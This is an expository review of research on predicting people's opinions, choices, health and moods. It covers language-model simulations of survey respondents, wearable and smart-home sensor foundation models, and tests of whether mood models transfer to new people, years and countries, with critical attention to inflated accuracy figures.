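Language models can also simulate how particular people would answer survey questions. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. To simulate each person, the researchers put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. They tested the simulations on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour.

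The simulations gave the person's actual answer 68.85% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated only 81.25% of their own answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a "normalised accuracy" of 0.85, which many people have since quoted as 85% accuracy.

Random guessing would have been right 27% of the time, which is a normalised accuracy of 0.33 rather than zero. The score can also exceed 1. Suppose someone answers yes to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time. Two of their answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a simulation that always answers yes will be right 80% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 1.18.

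In November 2026 Park and colleagues published a new version of the study that used Claude Opus 5.5 and added a baseline, which gave everyone the most common answer to each question. The baseline was right 59.3% of the time. Simulations that had only a person's demographics were right 60.4% of the time, and those that had both the interview and the person's other survey answers were right 72.8% of the time. Participants reproduced their own answers 79.5% of the time. The normalised score is therefore 0.75 for the baseline, which uses no information about the individual, and 0.92 for the richest simulations. A fairer measure is how much of the distance from the baseline to the participants' own consistency the simulations cover. The richest cover two-thirds of it, and the demographic ones about a twentieth.

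Some of this is simple retrieval, since the interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten. For about another four in ten, they gave the model a basis for inferring the answer. For example, a participant who mentions being a student probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of the interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

The simulations did much worse at predicting choices with money at stake. In five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger, every simulation missed people's choices by 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. Giving the model interviews or surveys made no difference, although people's choices were fairly stable, typically changing by 0.21 when they played again. A two-hour interview evidently helps a model predict what else people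 would report about themselves, but helps it much less to predict how they divide money.

### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

Park and colleagues restrict access to their interviews for privacy, but a second project made its data public. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over four rounds, covering personality, reasoning, economic preferences and classic experiments on biases. They then built a "digital twin" of each person by giving a language model most of that person's answers, and kept the rest for testing. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the twins were about 72% accurate, or 88% after normalising.

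Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new studies with the same people, on topics from luxury goods to sharing misinformation. They compared each person's answers with their twin's on 164 outcomes. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the two answers as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a 1-to-7 scale scores 0.83.

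| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the accuracy came from the language model's general knowledge of how people answer. Accuracy didn't differ by a statistically significant amount between twins given 14 facts and twins given 500 answers, though the full set improved the twins' ranking of people. Even so, a correlation of 0.197 explains about 4% of the variance.

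Peng and colleagues disagree with Park and colleagues partly about what to correlate. For each question, Peng and colleagues check whether the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. Park and colleagues compare each person's pattern of answers across questions, so a model can score well by predicting that most people are more agreeable than neurotic. In the 2026 version, simulations built from demographics reached a correlation of 0.73 for the Big Five, yet their predictions of the actual scores were no closer than the sample average. Simulations built from interviews and surveys did predict the scores better. Their correlation was 0.86, and the average error fell from 0.65 to 0.47 points on a five-point scale.

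The questions also differed. General Social Survey items resemble things people discuss in an interview or have answered in other surveys, while Peng and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar tasks. The newer model may also have helped. Park and colleagues checked for the fault that Peng and colleagues had found, and found it in the demographic simulations, which agreed with a simulation of no particular person 75% of the time and with the real person only 61% of the time. Simulations that used interviews and surveys agreed with the simulation of no particular person 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time. Nobody has yet run the richest simulations with the newest models on Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes, which would be the obvious way to settle why the results differ.

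Participants in Park and colleagues' study and their simulations also took part in five psychology experiments, and these results matter more for anyone hoping to use simulated people to choose a message. The simulations were good at ranking the experiments by effect size, with a correlation of 0.92, but they overestimated the effects by a median factor of 4.9 when based on interviews and surveys and 8.2 when based on demographics alone. Five experiments are very few, but if the pattern holds, simulations could help a campaign decide which message to try first. The campaign would still need to test the message on real people to find out whether it was worth sending.

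### Centaur

Centaur was built to predict choices rather than opinions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*) trained Llama 3.1 70B on records of psychology experiments. *Synthetic Personalities* reports that the training data covered more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices in 160 experiments. Given the instructions and a participant's choices so far, Centaur predicts the next choice. For participants who were not in its training data, its predictions were generally better than those of the models psychologists built for each experiment.

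Critics accept that Centaur predicts well but doubt that it works as a model of the mind. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) showed that it can behave in ways no person could, such as recalling far longer strings of digits. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions of some experiments with an instruction to always give the same answer. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often went on predicting the choices that participants had made under the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in the sequences of choices that didn't depend on what the task was. Such patterns are adequate for predicting behaviour in a familiar experiment, but they make Centaur a poor guide to how people would react if somebody changed the situation to influence them.

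### Life outcomes

Events years ahead are harder to predict than opinions and laboratory choices, which are close in time to the data that predict them. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict how children and their families would be doing when the child was 15. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on some 4,200 American families, covering the child's birth to age 9. The best models explained about 20% of the variance in school grades and in material hardship, but only about 5% for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent's losing a job. These models barely beat a regression with four variables that experts had picked.

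The choice of method can't explain much of this, since the teams tried very different ones and their predictions resembled each other more than they resembled the truth. The data are a more likely explanation, because a few thousand families are not many for learning complicated patterns, and surveys miss things. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had lacked. They separate errors that more families or better algorithms could reduce from errors that would remain even with unlimited families. The second kind arises when a survey doesn't ask about something important, measures it badly, or takes place before it happens, as when a child surveyed at age 9 falls ill at 13.

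In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) used a much larger dataset, Danish registers covering some six million people. They treated each life as a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis, a new job or a change of income, and trained a model called life2vec on the sequences much as one trains a language model on sentences. Life2vec did about 11% better than the next best method at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. The detailed records and flexible model produced a real but modest gain. Early death often follows illnesses that the registers already contain, so the result doesn't show that the same approach would predict a child's grades.

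Unforeseeable events are less of a problem for a system that has regular contact with a person. Someone who is made redundant may tell a chatbot the same evening, while a survey they answered six years earlier can't include it.

### Reading a claim of 90% accuracy

A buyer can conclude almost nothing from a company's claim that its profiles or simulated customers are 90% accurate without knowing what the 90% refers to. Park and colleagues' best simulations could truthfully be advertised as 92% accurate because of normalising, although they got 73% of answers right and always choosing the most common answer got 59%.

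The mix of people in the test matters just as much. In Kosinski and colleagues' sample, 4.3% of the men were gay, so a program that labelled every man straight would have been right 95.7% of the time without using anyone's likes. News reports gave life2vec an accuracy of 78%, but half of the people in that test had died. Very few people of that age die within four years, so predicting that everyone will survive would be right far more than 78% of the time in the real population. A test can also be too similar to the training data. Burr and Cristianini mention a program that recognises emotions in faces, which was 95.71% accurate on the photo collection its developers had trained it on and 65.39% accurate on another.

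Predictions from online traces are most usefully compared with what the buyer already knows. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reports that likes and status updates predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans with a correlation of up to 0.43, which explains about 18% of the variance. Ordinary facts about a person would explain some of the same variance. Adding the Facebook data to a range of socio-demographic variables raised the share of variance explained by 6 to 16 percentage points, depending on the variables. A lender that already has those facts would gain only that increase from the Facebook data.

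## Prediction studies: wearables, phones and homes

A watch produces only numbers, without the meaning that a like or a post already has for a human reader. Researchers need several steps to turn those numbers into a statement such as "this person is probably depressed", and most of the steps discard information.

### From sensor readings to a label

An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes. A pulse sensor shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back as blood pumps past. Software first cuts the readings into time windows. A 30-second window with 20 accelerometer readings a second contains 1,800 numbers (30 × 20 × 3), which is usually enough to tell walking from sitting. Answering questions about health takes a window of a day or a week.

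The next step is to summarise each window. In the older method, researchers choose the summaries themselves, such as average heart rate or the hour when activity peaks. These are called engineered features. In the newer method, a neural network trained on unlabelled data produces an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that mean nothing individually. A small predictor then turns the features or the embedding into an answer. This predictor is often a weighted sum, like the one that predicted age from Facebook likes.

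Researchers fit the weights using data from people for whom they already have the answer, usually from a blood test, a reported diagnosis or a questionnaire. These labels are expensive because nobody can add them later by inspecting the data, as they could with photographs. An accelerometer trace doesn't let a person see whether its owner was anxious. Foundation models need fewer labels because they learn the embedding from unlabelled data from millions of people, and only the small predictor needs labelled data. As with personality, the predictions can be no more valid than the questionnaires or tests that supplied the labels.

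### Learning from days with gaps

Google's SensorFM, described in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* in May 2026, is the largest attempt at this so far. Google's watches don't keep the raw signals because doing so would use too much battery and storage, so SensorFM starts from 34 features a minute, derived from five sensors that measure pulse, movement, skin temperature, skin conductance and altitude. It takes in 24 hours of data at a time and divides each feature's day into 72 patches of 20 minutes.

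It learns by masked reconstruction, in which the training program hides some of the patches and the network predicts them from the rest. Suppose a man's heart rate averaged 118 between 2.00 and 2.20 pm, and the program hides that patch. The network still has his step count for those 20 minutes, which was 2,000, and his earlier pulse, which was 70. If it predicts 105, the program adjusts it slightly so that its next prediction would be closer. To predict well, the network has to learn how pulse, movement, sleep and time of day are related.

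The program hides data in three ways. It removes 80% of the patches at random, removes every signal for blocks of time, as if the man had taken off the watch, or removes some signals entirely, as if their sensors had failed.

Real days also have gaps. If the man charges his watch from six to seven in the evening, it has no heart rate readings for that hour. SensorFM marks those patches as missing, just like the hidden ones, but the training program never scores the network's predictions for them. If the developers had first filled the gap with a straight line, the network would have learned to reproduce invented values.

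The same ability is useful for repairing incomplete records. The researchers deleted an hour of data from each day for people who weren't in the training data. The true average was 6,227 steps a day. The remaining data gave an average of 5,959, and SensorFM's reconstruction gave 6,208.

### Five million people

The training data came from five million people who wore a Fitbit or Pixel watch between September 2024 and September 2025, with up to ten weeks from each. The paper reports a total of more than one trillion minutes, which is too high to match its other figures. It also reports two billion hours, or 120 billion minutes, and 175 million day-long samples, which contain 252 billion minutes. Even if all five million people had worn their watches for every minute of the ten weeks, the total would be 504 billion. The reported total may count each of the five sensors separately, which would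 turn 252 billion into about 1.26 trillion, but the paper doesn't explain how it was calculated.

The researchers trained models of four sizes, from about 100,000 to about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on data from 5,000 to five million people. More data did not improve the smallest model, whose average AUC on yes-or-no health questions was 0.66 with both 5,000 and five million people. The largest model's average rose from 0.63 with 5,000 people to 0.75 with five million. When model size and the number of people both grew tenfold at each step, the average rose from 0.66 to 0.68, 0.71 and 0.75.

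The paper concludes that the method has not yet reached its limit. That may be true if models keep growing, but adding data from more people would probably help little on its own. For the largest model, going from 500,000 people to five million raised the average AUC from 0.746 to 0.752.

### What SensorFM can tell about a person

The researchers tested SensorFM on 35 prediction tasks, using data from 13,985 American participants in three other studies. They kept the network fixed, averaged each person's embeddings across all days and added a measure of how much the days varied. They then compressed the result to 50 numbers, fitted a weighted sum of these on four-fifths of the people and tested it on the remaining fifth.

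SensorFM beat the same kind of predictor built on 680 engineered features on 34 of the 35 tasks, losing only on pre-diabetes. A more demanding comparison is with a predictor that uses only age, sex, body-mass index and race. By the paper's count, SensorFM beat that predictor on 24 of 30 tasks, although the comparison applies to 31 of the tasks in the results. It lost on three heart-disease risk scores, which doctors calculate partly from age and sex, and on high blood lipids, pre-diabetes, diabetes medication and treatment for sleep disorders.

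It did best, relative to demographics, on mental health and lifestyle. The figures below are AUCs.

| What the model predicts | Demographics only | Engineered features | SensorFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire score of 10 or more | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Anxiety questionnaire score of 10 or more | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Persistent stress | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Diagnosis of depression or anxiety | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
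| Medication for depression or anxiety | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Currently working | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Smoking | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| On Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Disability | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Disability that affects work | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| No regular medication | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Having a job is the easiest of these to predict, perhaps because people with jobs often wake at the same time five days a week. Use of medication for depression or anxiety is easier to predict than the conditions themselves, possibly because some of these drugs directly affect the pulse, while depression affects people's daily lives in many different ways.

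An AUC of 0.73 for depression is far too low for diagnosis. About 29% of the people tested scored 10 or more on the questionnaire, so flagging everybody would give an F1 score of 0.45, compared with SensorFM's 0.54. SensorFM's predictions of the questionnaire score had a correlation of 0.45 with the actual scores, so the watch data account for about 20% of the differences between people, compared with 9% for demographics. This is slightly better than predictions of most personality traits from Facebook likes.

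Some of this is demographic information in another form. SensorFM's estimates of age correlate with actual age at 0.92, and adding age, sex, body-mass index and race to the predictor's inputs hardly improves its results for depression (from 0.726 to 0.730). When labels are very scarce, asking people for these facts often works better than using the embedding.

In more than 30,000 experiments, the researchers also had language models write and test their own predictors to replace the weighted sum. This improved results on most tasks. The correlation for one of the heart-risk scores rose from 0.78 to 0.90, but for the depression score it rose only from 0.459 to 0.465. Changing the predictor can't help much if the embedding contains little more information about mood, or if the questionnaire is a noisy measure of it.

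Google also gave SensorFM's predictions to a chatbot that writes health advice. Four doctors rated its summaries for 31 real people without knowing which ones used the predictions. They preferred the summaries that did, and rated them about as highly as summaries based on the true values. But true values were available only for metabolic conditions, so only the chatbot with SensorFM had predictions about mood and sleep. The doctors also disagreed so much about whether the advice was justified that their ratings on that point were close to useless. Nobody tested whether the people would have followed the advice.

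### Steps and sleep against raw signals

In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues at Apple (2025) used 27 quantities, such as steps, walking speed, resting heart rate and stairs climbed, that Apple's watches and phones already calculate from raw sensor data. They had about 15 million weeks of hourly data from 161,855 people, so each week of a person's data was a table with 168 rows and 27 columns. Where a value was missing, they inserted the average over all participants and recorded the gap in an extra column.

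Masked reconstruction worked badly on this table, possibly because hourly behaviour is noisy. The researchers instead used contrastive training, which adjusts the network to give similar embeddings to two separate weeks of one person's data and dissimilar embeddings to data from different people. The network therefore learns what stays the same about a person from week to week but differs between people, which is close to the definition of a person model.

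The behavioural model explained 59% of the variance in how long people slept, compared with 11% for an earlier Apple model of the raw pulse signal. The behavioural model was also slightly better at detecting respiratory infections and injuries. The pulse model was better at detecting diabetes (an AUC of 0.83 against 0.77) and at 29 of 47 past diagnoses and medications.

The watch records the raw pulse signal only a few times a day, whereas the behavioural data cover every hour, including the night, so this result doesn't mean that steps carry more information than a pulse. For most purposes the two complement each other. Together they detected pregnancy with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for behaviour alone and 0.87 for pulse alone, and the combination was best on 42 of the 47 diagnoses and medications.

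However, the behavioural model was only slightly better than a simple predictor that used just demographics and the average and spread of each quantity. It beat that predictor on 39 of those 47 outcomes, typically by 0.017.

A third group, Wu, Zhu and Xu (2026), used only step counts. *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction* describes StepFM, a network of 3.4 million parameters trained on 141 million minutes of step counts, a tiny fraction of Google's data. StepFM learns by predicting the next hour's steps from the hours before. Its average AUC for 21 health conditions was 0.732, compared with 0.707 for a weighted sum of engineered step features. Its AUC was 0.85 for diabetes, 0.83 for heart failure and 0.66 for depression.

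Hourly totals seem to miss detail that helps prediction. Half an hour of jogging and a morning of pottering about the house can produce the same number of steps. When Wu and colleagues gave the network minute-by-minute data within each hour, its average AUC rose from 0.710 to 0.728, the largest gain from any of their additions.

All the models that Wu and colleagues compared predicted roughly the same conditions well and the same ones poorly. They infer that how closely a disease is linked to physical activity limits prediction more than the choice of model does. This is plausible, but age may be part of the explanation. Older people tend to walk less and have more heart disease, so a model can predict heart failure fairly well just by detecting movement patterns typical of old age.

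### Recognising activities

Activity recognition is the simpler task of identifying what a person is doing now. It is a kind of state estimate, and it works well for basic movements. *Foundation Models Defining A New Era In Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 132 papers and traces the same shift from engineered features to pretrained networks, with most of the foundation models appearing since 2024.

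*Inertia-1* (Xu, Anand and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for current scores. The researchers trained many kinds of model on wrist recordings from about 14,000 people and tested them on ten collections of labelled movement, including household tasks, sports and gym exercises. The best model for each collection had an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99. The figure for CAPTURE-24, which consists of wrist recordings from people's ordinary lives, was one of the lower ones, at 0.93. AUC measures only ranking, so a model that scores 0.93 can still mislabel many windows of a recording.

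Pretraining raised the best score for recognising activities by an average of 4 points out of 100, and for predicting diseases from the same kind of data by about 20. Basic activities leave little room for improvement, since a network trained from scratch on one small dataset often scores above 0.9. Even one accelerometer reading a second was enough for competitive results. The disease results are less reliable. Eight pretraining methods gave AUCs for diabetes from 0.53, barely better than guessing, to 0.79, and no method was consistently best. Anyone who picks the highest score after seeing the results will overestimate how well prediction would work for the next disease.

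Activities are harder to recognise when they aren't clearly separated. Bian and colleagues point out that activities have fuzzy boundaries and contain one another, as chopping is part of cooking, which is part of an evening routine. Transitions between activities and the person's goal are hard to identify with a classifier that processes one short window of data at a time. The signal also changes with the person's gait, clothing and tiredness, and with where they wear the sensor.

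### Sensors in the home

Household devices are the least studied of the three sources of data, and most of the research uses simple, purpose-built sensors rather than televisions or smart speakers. A motion detector switches on when someone walks past, a magnetic switch detects when a cupboard opens, and a pressure mat detects when someone is in bed. The resulting data are a list of irregularly timed events, such as "07:02, kitchen motion, on".

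A recogniser has to infer the activity from the sequence of sensor readings. Movement in the hallway after movement in the bedroom suggests that someone has got up, while the same movement after the front door opens suggests that someone has come home. Models trained in one house are also hard to use in another, because the next house has different sensors in different rooms.

*DomusFM* (Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by describing each sensor in words. Its foundation model uses a small language model to turn the names of the object, the room and the sensor type each into an embedding, a list of numbers. A stove and an oven get similar embeddings even in different houses. The model adds the time of day, the day of the week and whether the sensor went on or off, and processes 30 events at a time. It learns by contrastive training, with some details or whole events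 hidden, so that a sequence and its damaged copy get similar embeddings.

The researchers trained DomusFM on six of seven public datasets, then adapted it to the seventh using 5% to 30% of that home's labelled training data. They repeated this with each dataset held out in turn. DomusFM recognised activities better than an established smart-home network on all seven datasets, with the largest lead when the least labelled data was available.

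The test by Fiori and colleagues is realistic in one respect, because they kept the stretches labelled "Other", when the resident was between activities or doing something that wasn't on the list. Every collection contains such stretches, but most studies delete them, which makes the scores look better than they would be in a real home.

Their test may also be too easy because each window of 30 events shares 29 of them with the next. If neighbouring windows can be split between the training and test data, the model will be tested on near-copies of its training examples. Fiori and colleagues describe the split only as standard five-fold cross-validation. A stricter test would train the model on a home's first weeks and test it on later ones.

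In a family home, a kitchen sensor doesn't record who set it off, which is the same weakness the television had in the earlier example. Three of the collections also avoid this problem because each comes from a home with only one occupant, and Fiori and colleagues chose two of them partly for that reason.

According to *MARAuder's Map* (2025), most existing activity recognisers classify a window of sensor data that somebody has already cut to fit one activity, whereas a system in use receives a continuous stream. The stream has no labels showing when an activity begins, so a program that can identify cooking from a clip of it may still be slow to notice that cooking has started.

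### Bodies and routines, but seldom decisions

Almost everything these models predict is a fact about someone's body, health or routine. SensorFM's 35 tasks cover demographics, lifestyle, the heart, metabolism, mental health and sleep. StepFM's 21 are all health conditions. Most of the predicted facts are lasting characteristics, with one answer per person, so a good score shows that a model can tell people apart, not that it can follow one person's changes over time. According to the Google paper, a model of a population is not a forecast for an individual. Apple's model detects some changes, such as an infection or a pregnancy, but Erturk and colleagues didn't design it to forecast anything.

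When researchers do forecast, they mostly forecast the sensor signal. SensorFM can predict the next three hours of a person's record with about a third less squared error than guessing the average. DomusFM predicts the next few household events, such as a cupboard opening, which is the closest any of these models comes to predicting what a person will do next. Fiori and colleagues say predicting such events has received less attention than recognition.

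The choice of sensors is partly responsible. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models*, note that most large models use physiological or motion data, and that work on location and surroundings is scattered and small in scale. The three datasets they list that combine a person's location with other sensor data have between 44 and 77 participants. Knowing where someone is and who is nearby probably helps predict their next decision more than knowing their skin temperature does, and a phone could supply much of this information.

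State estimates could still help a system influence people. If it can detect when someone is awake, resting or under stress, it could choose a better moment to send a message, and researchers have started to use heart rate in persuasion experiments. But timing is a small part of influencing someone. A smart home may learn to predict that a woman will open the fridge just after seven every morning. Unlike the system in the earlier closed café example, it doesn't represent what she wants or believes, so it couldn't predict that a message about the empty milk carton might send her to the shop.

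## Transfer tests: do the models work on new people, years and countries?

Researchers usually test a model on people from the same study as its training data, who tend to be alike in age, place and daily routine. For example, SensorFM's AUC of 0.73 for depression came from tests on new people in the same studies. A transfer test is harder because it uses people, years, devices or countries that are not in the training data. Models of mood and mental health have mostly done badly on these tests.

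### Three ways to split the data

Suppose a researcher has a month of phone data from each of 100 people. Training a model on everyone's first three weeks and testing it on the fourth shows how well it works for people it already has data on. Training it on 80 people and testing it on the other 20 shows how well it would work for a new user. Training it on all 100 and testing it on a study from another year or country shows how well it would work elsewhere. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argue in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* that the split between training and test data should match the way people will use the model.

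Many studies instead shuffle all the records and test on a random share of them, so the same people appear in both the training and the test data. Saeb and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented study of Parkinson's disease. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2, and the study has ten recordings of each person. If the researchers hold out one recording at random, nine others from the same person stay in the training data. Each person walks at a different speed, so the model scores 100% by recognising the person rather than the disease. If the researchers hold out whole people, it gets only about half right, because one of the healthy people walks more slowly than one of the patients.

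The same thing happens with real data. Saeb and colleagues trained a model to recognise six activities, such as sitting and climbing stairs, from phone sensors. With a random split, its error rate was about 2%, even with data from only two people. When they split the data by person, the error rate was 27% with two people and about 7% with 30. They also reviewed studies that used phones or wearables to predict clinical outcomes, and almost half used a random split.

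### Depression in four different years

Few researchers had tested models of everyday behaviour across studies until *GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) provided data that made such tests easy. The study followed students at an American university for ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. Some students took part more than once, so the 497 people supplied 705 person-years of data. An app recorded location, screen use, calls and nearby Bluetooth devices, and a Fitbit recorded steps and sleep.

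The researchers then compared 18 algorithms, nine from earlier depression studies and nine designed to cope with differences between datasets. Each used 28 days of data to predict whether a student's questionnaire would show at least mild symptoms. The score was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of cases and the share of non-cases identified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

When the researchers trained on the first 80% of each student's data from one year and tested on the rest, the best algorithm scored 0.691. When they trained the same algorithm on three years and tested it on the fourth, it scored 0.502. The highest score any algorithm got on a new year was 0.547. When they trained on the years before the pandemic and tested on the later ones, or the reverse, the best score was 0.528.

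In all four years, students with more depressive symptoms tended to sleep less and unlock their phones more at night, but the correlations were weak. It was much easier to identify a student from the data than to detect depression. Given ten days of data from each of the 705 person-years, a simple model matched another day's data to the right person-year about 26% of the time, compared with 0.14% for guessing. With 50 days, it was right 46% of the time.

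### New countries and new situations

Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues collected about 330,000 mood reports in autumn 2020 from 678 students in China, Denmark, India, Italy, Mexico, Mongolia, Paraguay and Britain. In *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models* (2022), their models used ten minutes of phone data around each report to predict whether the mood was negative.

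For new students in the country that supplied the training data, the average AUC was 0.51, about the same as guessing. Models trained on one other country averaged between 0.46 and 0.55, and models trained on the seven other countries scored between 0.41 and 0.56. Neither local nor foreign models worked, so local models had no clear advantage. The pandemic may have contributed to the poor results, since location sensors had little to record for students who rarely went out. Some samples were also small, with only 20 students in Mexico.

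Changing the situation can reduce a model's performance as much as changing the population. Sahu, Gupta and Lone (2025), in *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?*, measured the heart signals and skin conductance of 111 students in India during a speech, a group discussion and an interview. When trained and tested on the same activity, the best model distinguished anxious students from the others with an AUC of 0.82. When the researchers trained models on one activity and tested them on another, the best AUCs were only 0.59 to 0.62, even though the students were the same.

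The researchers also trained models on their own data and tested them on two public datasets from other countries, and vice versa. The best scores averaged 0.62 when both groups gave speeches and 0.67 for the other combinations. All these figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best results from more than 3,300 models.

### Why staying at home is hard to interpret

One reason for these failures is that the same behaviour means different things in different places. Meegahapola and colleagues point out that cycling is ordinary transport in Aalborg but may be only a form of exercise in Ulaanbaatar. In Britain, students were alone for 87% of their negative reports and 68% of their positive ones, while in China and Denmark being alone was more common in positive reports. In Mongolia, students were at home for 90% of their positive reports but only 67% of their negative ones.

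The meaning of a behaviour can also change over time. Suppose 40 of 100 students have symptoms of depression during an ordinary term. Of those 40, 24 spend more than 20 hours a day at home, and so do 18 of the other 60. A model that flags everyone who stays home that long catches 60% of the cases and correctly clears 70% of the other students, so its balanced accuracy is 0.65. If a lockdown then keeps all 100 students home that long, the model flags everyone. It catches every case but clears nobody, so its balanced accuracy falls to 0.5.

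Retraining the model during the lockdown might help only briefly. In the GLOBEM data, daily steps fell by nearly half in spring 2020. A year later the students were travelling about as far as before the pandemic but still walking much less.

Comparing each student with everyone else that week would correct for the lockdown, but not for illness. A student with flu may stay in for five days while her friends go to lectures, which looks like social withdrawal in the location data. Comparing her with her own past doesn't help, because five days in bed are unusual for her too. If she wears a smartwatch, a raised resting heart rate might reveal the flu. *TimeSRL* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of two students who both move less, sleep badly and use their phones late at night, although one is becoming depressed and the other has exams.

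Models have little data from which to learn such distinctions. GLOBEM has only about 12 questionnaire scores per person per year, and these labels are noisy. On the weekly questionnaire, one extra point can move a student from the healthy group to the group with symptoms.

### How much a person's own data helps

A system may be able to overcome most of these problems by collecting a few weeks of data from each user. The eight-country study seems to support this. When Meegahapola and colleagues added half of each test student's own records to the training data, the average AUC of the country-specific models rose from 0.51 to 0.85. The new scores ranged from 0.78 in China to 0.98 in Mexico. A single model for all eight countries reached 0.83. Models that started from another country's data improved less, to between 0.66 and 0.73.

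However, the researchers chose that half at random rather than by date. The app asked about mood every 30 to 60 minutes, so a model could be trained on a student's report from two o'clock and tested on the one from half past two. It could also do well by identifying students who were usually cheerful, much as the model in the Parkinson's example identified people by their walking speed.

A person's usual mood is a strong predictor of their mood on a given day. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, found that guessing each person's own average could explain over 80% of the variance in some mood measures. Suppose Ana is happy on 90% of days and Ben on 20%. Always guessing "happy" for Ana and "unhappy" for Ben is right 85% of the time, while guessing "happy" for both is right 55% of the time. A sensor model that is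 right 80% of the time looks good compared with guessing "happy" for both, but it is less accurate than guessing each person's usual mood.

DeMasi and colleagues found that about 77% of the studies they reviewed ignored the personal baseline. They propose reporting "user lift", a model's improvement over that baseline. *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* reports that in seven mobile-health datasets, using a person's last answer or their average as the prediction sometimes matched or beat untuned machine-learning models.

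*EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, September 2026) reported a stricter test. The researchers followed 282 students at a Korean university in three yearly waves from 2020 to 2022, using Android phones and Fitbits, and collected 53,139 reports. The models predicted whether each rating was high or low. For the test on the same people, the researchers trained the models on the first 60% of each person's reports, used the next 20% to choose settings and tested on the last 20%. The table shows the best model's AUC for each test.

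| What the model predicts | Same people, later reports | New people, same wave | A different wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.627 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Arousal (how energised the person feels) | 0.609 | 0.584 | 0.564 |
| Valence (how pleasant the mood is) | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.541 |
| Disturbance of the current task | 0.555 | 0.558 | 0.537 |
| Average | 0.598 | 0.568 | 0.542 |

Having a person's earlier data therefore improved results by about 0.03, compared with 0.34 in the eight-country study. The order of the data is probably not the only reason for the difference. The paper's description suggests that the cut-off between high and low stress was each person's own median. If so, knowing who was usually stressed would not have helped a model either. The drop in the last column could have several causes, because the students, phones, sensors and questionnaires all changed between waves.

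The GLOBEM results are similar. When Xu and colleagues trained on students in one year and tested on the same students in another, the best score was 0.573, slightly above the 0.547 for a new year in general. The benefit also varies between people. In *Predicting Mood Based on the Social Context*, models explained an average of only 6% of the variance in mood. They explained up to 30% for some participants but did worse than a simple baseline for others.

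A few weeks of personal data helps, but much less than the most often quoted figures suggest. Part of the benefit comes from knowing the person's usual mood, which a handful of questions could establish without sensors.

### Whether language models have narrowed the gap

Language models have narrowed the gap a little. TimeSRL, published in May 2026, uses a small language model with four billion parameters. It first describes two weeks of sensor data in words, then predicts an anxiety or depression score from that description alone. Fan and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding predictions close to the true score. They hoped descriptions such as "increasingly irregular sleep" would transfer better than raw numbers.

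Researchers tested TimeSRL on three of the GLOBEM years, training on two and holding out the third each time. On a scale from 0 to 6, its average error was 1.24 points for anxiety and 1.22 for depression, about 0.04 points lower than the best earlier methods' errors of 1.28 and 1.26. GPT-5.0, which had no special training for the task, had larger errors of 1.37 and 1.68. The results don't include the error from predicting the same score for everyone, so it is hard to tell how much any of these methods had learned.

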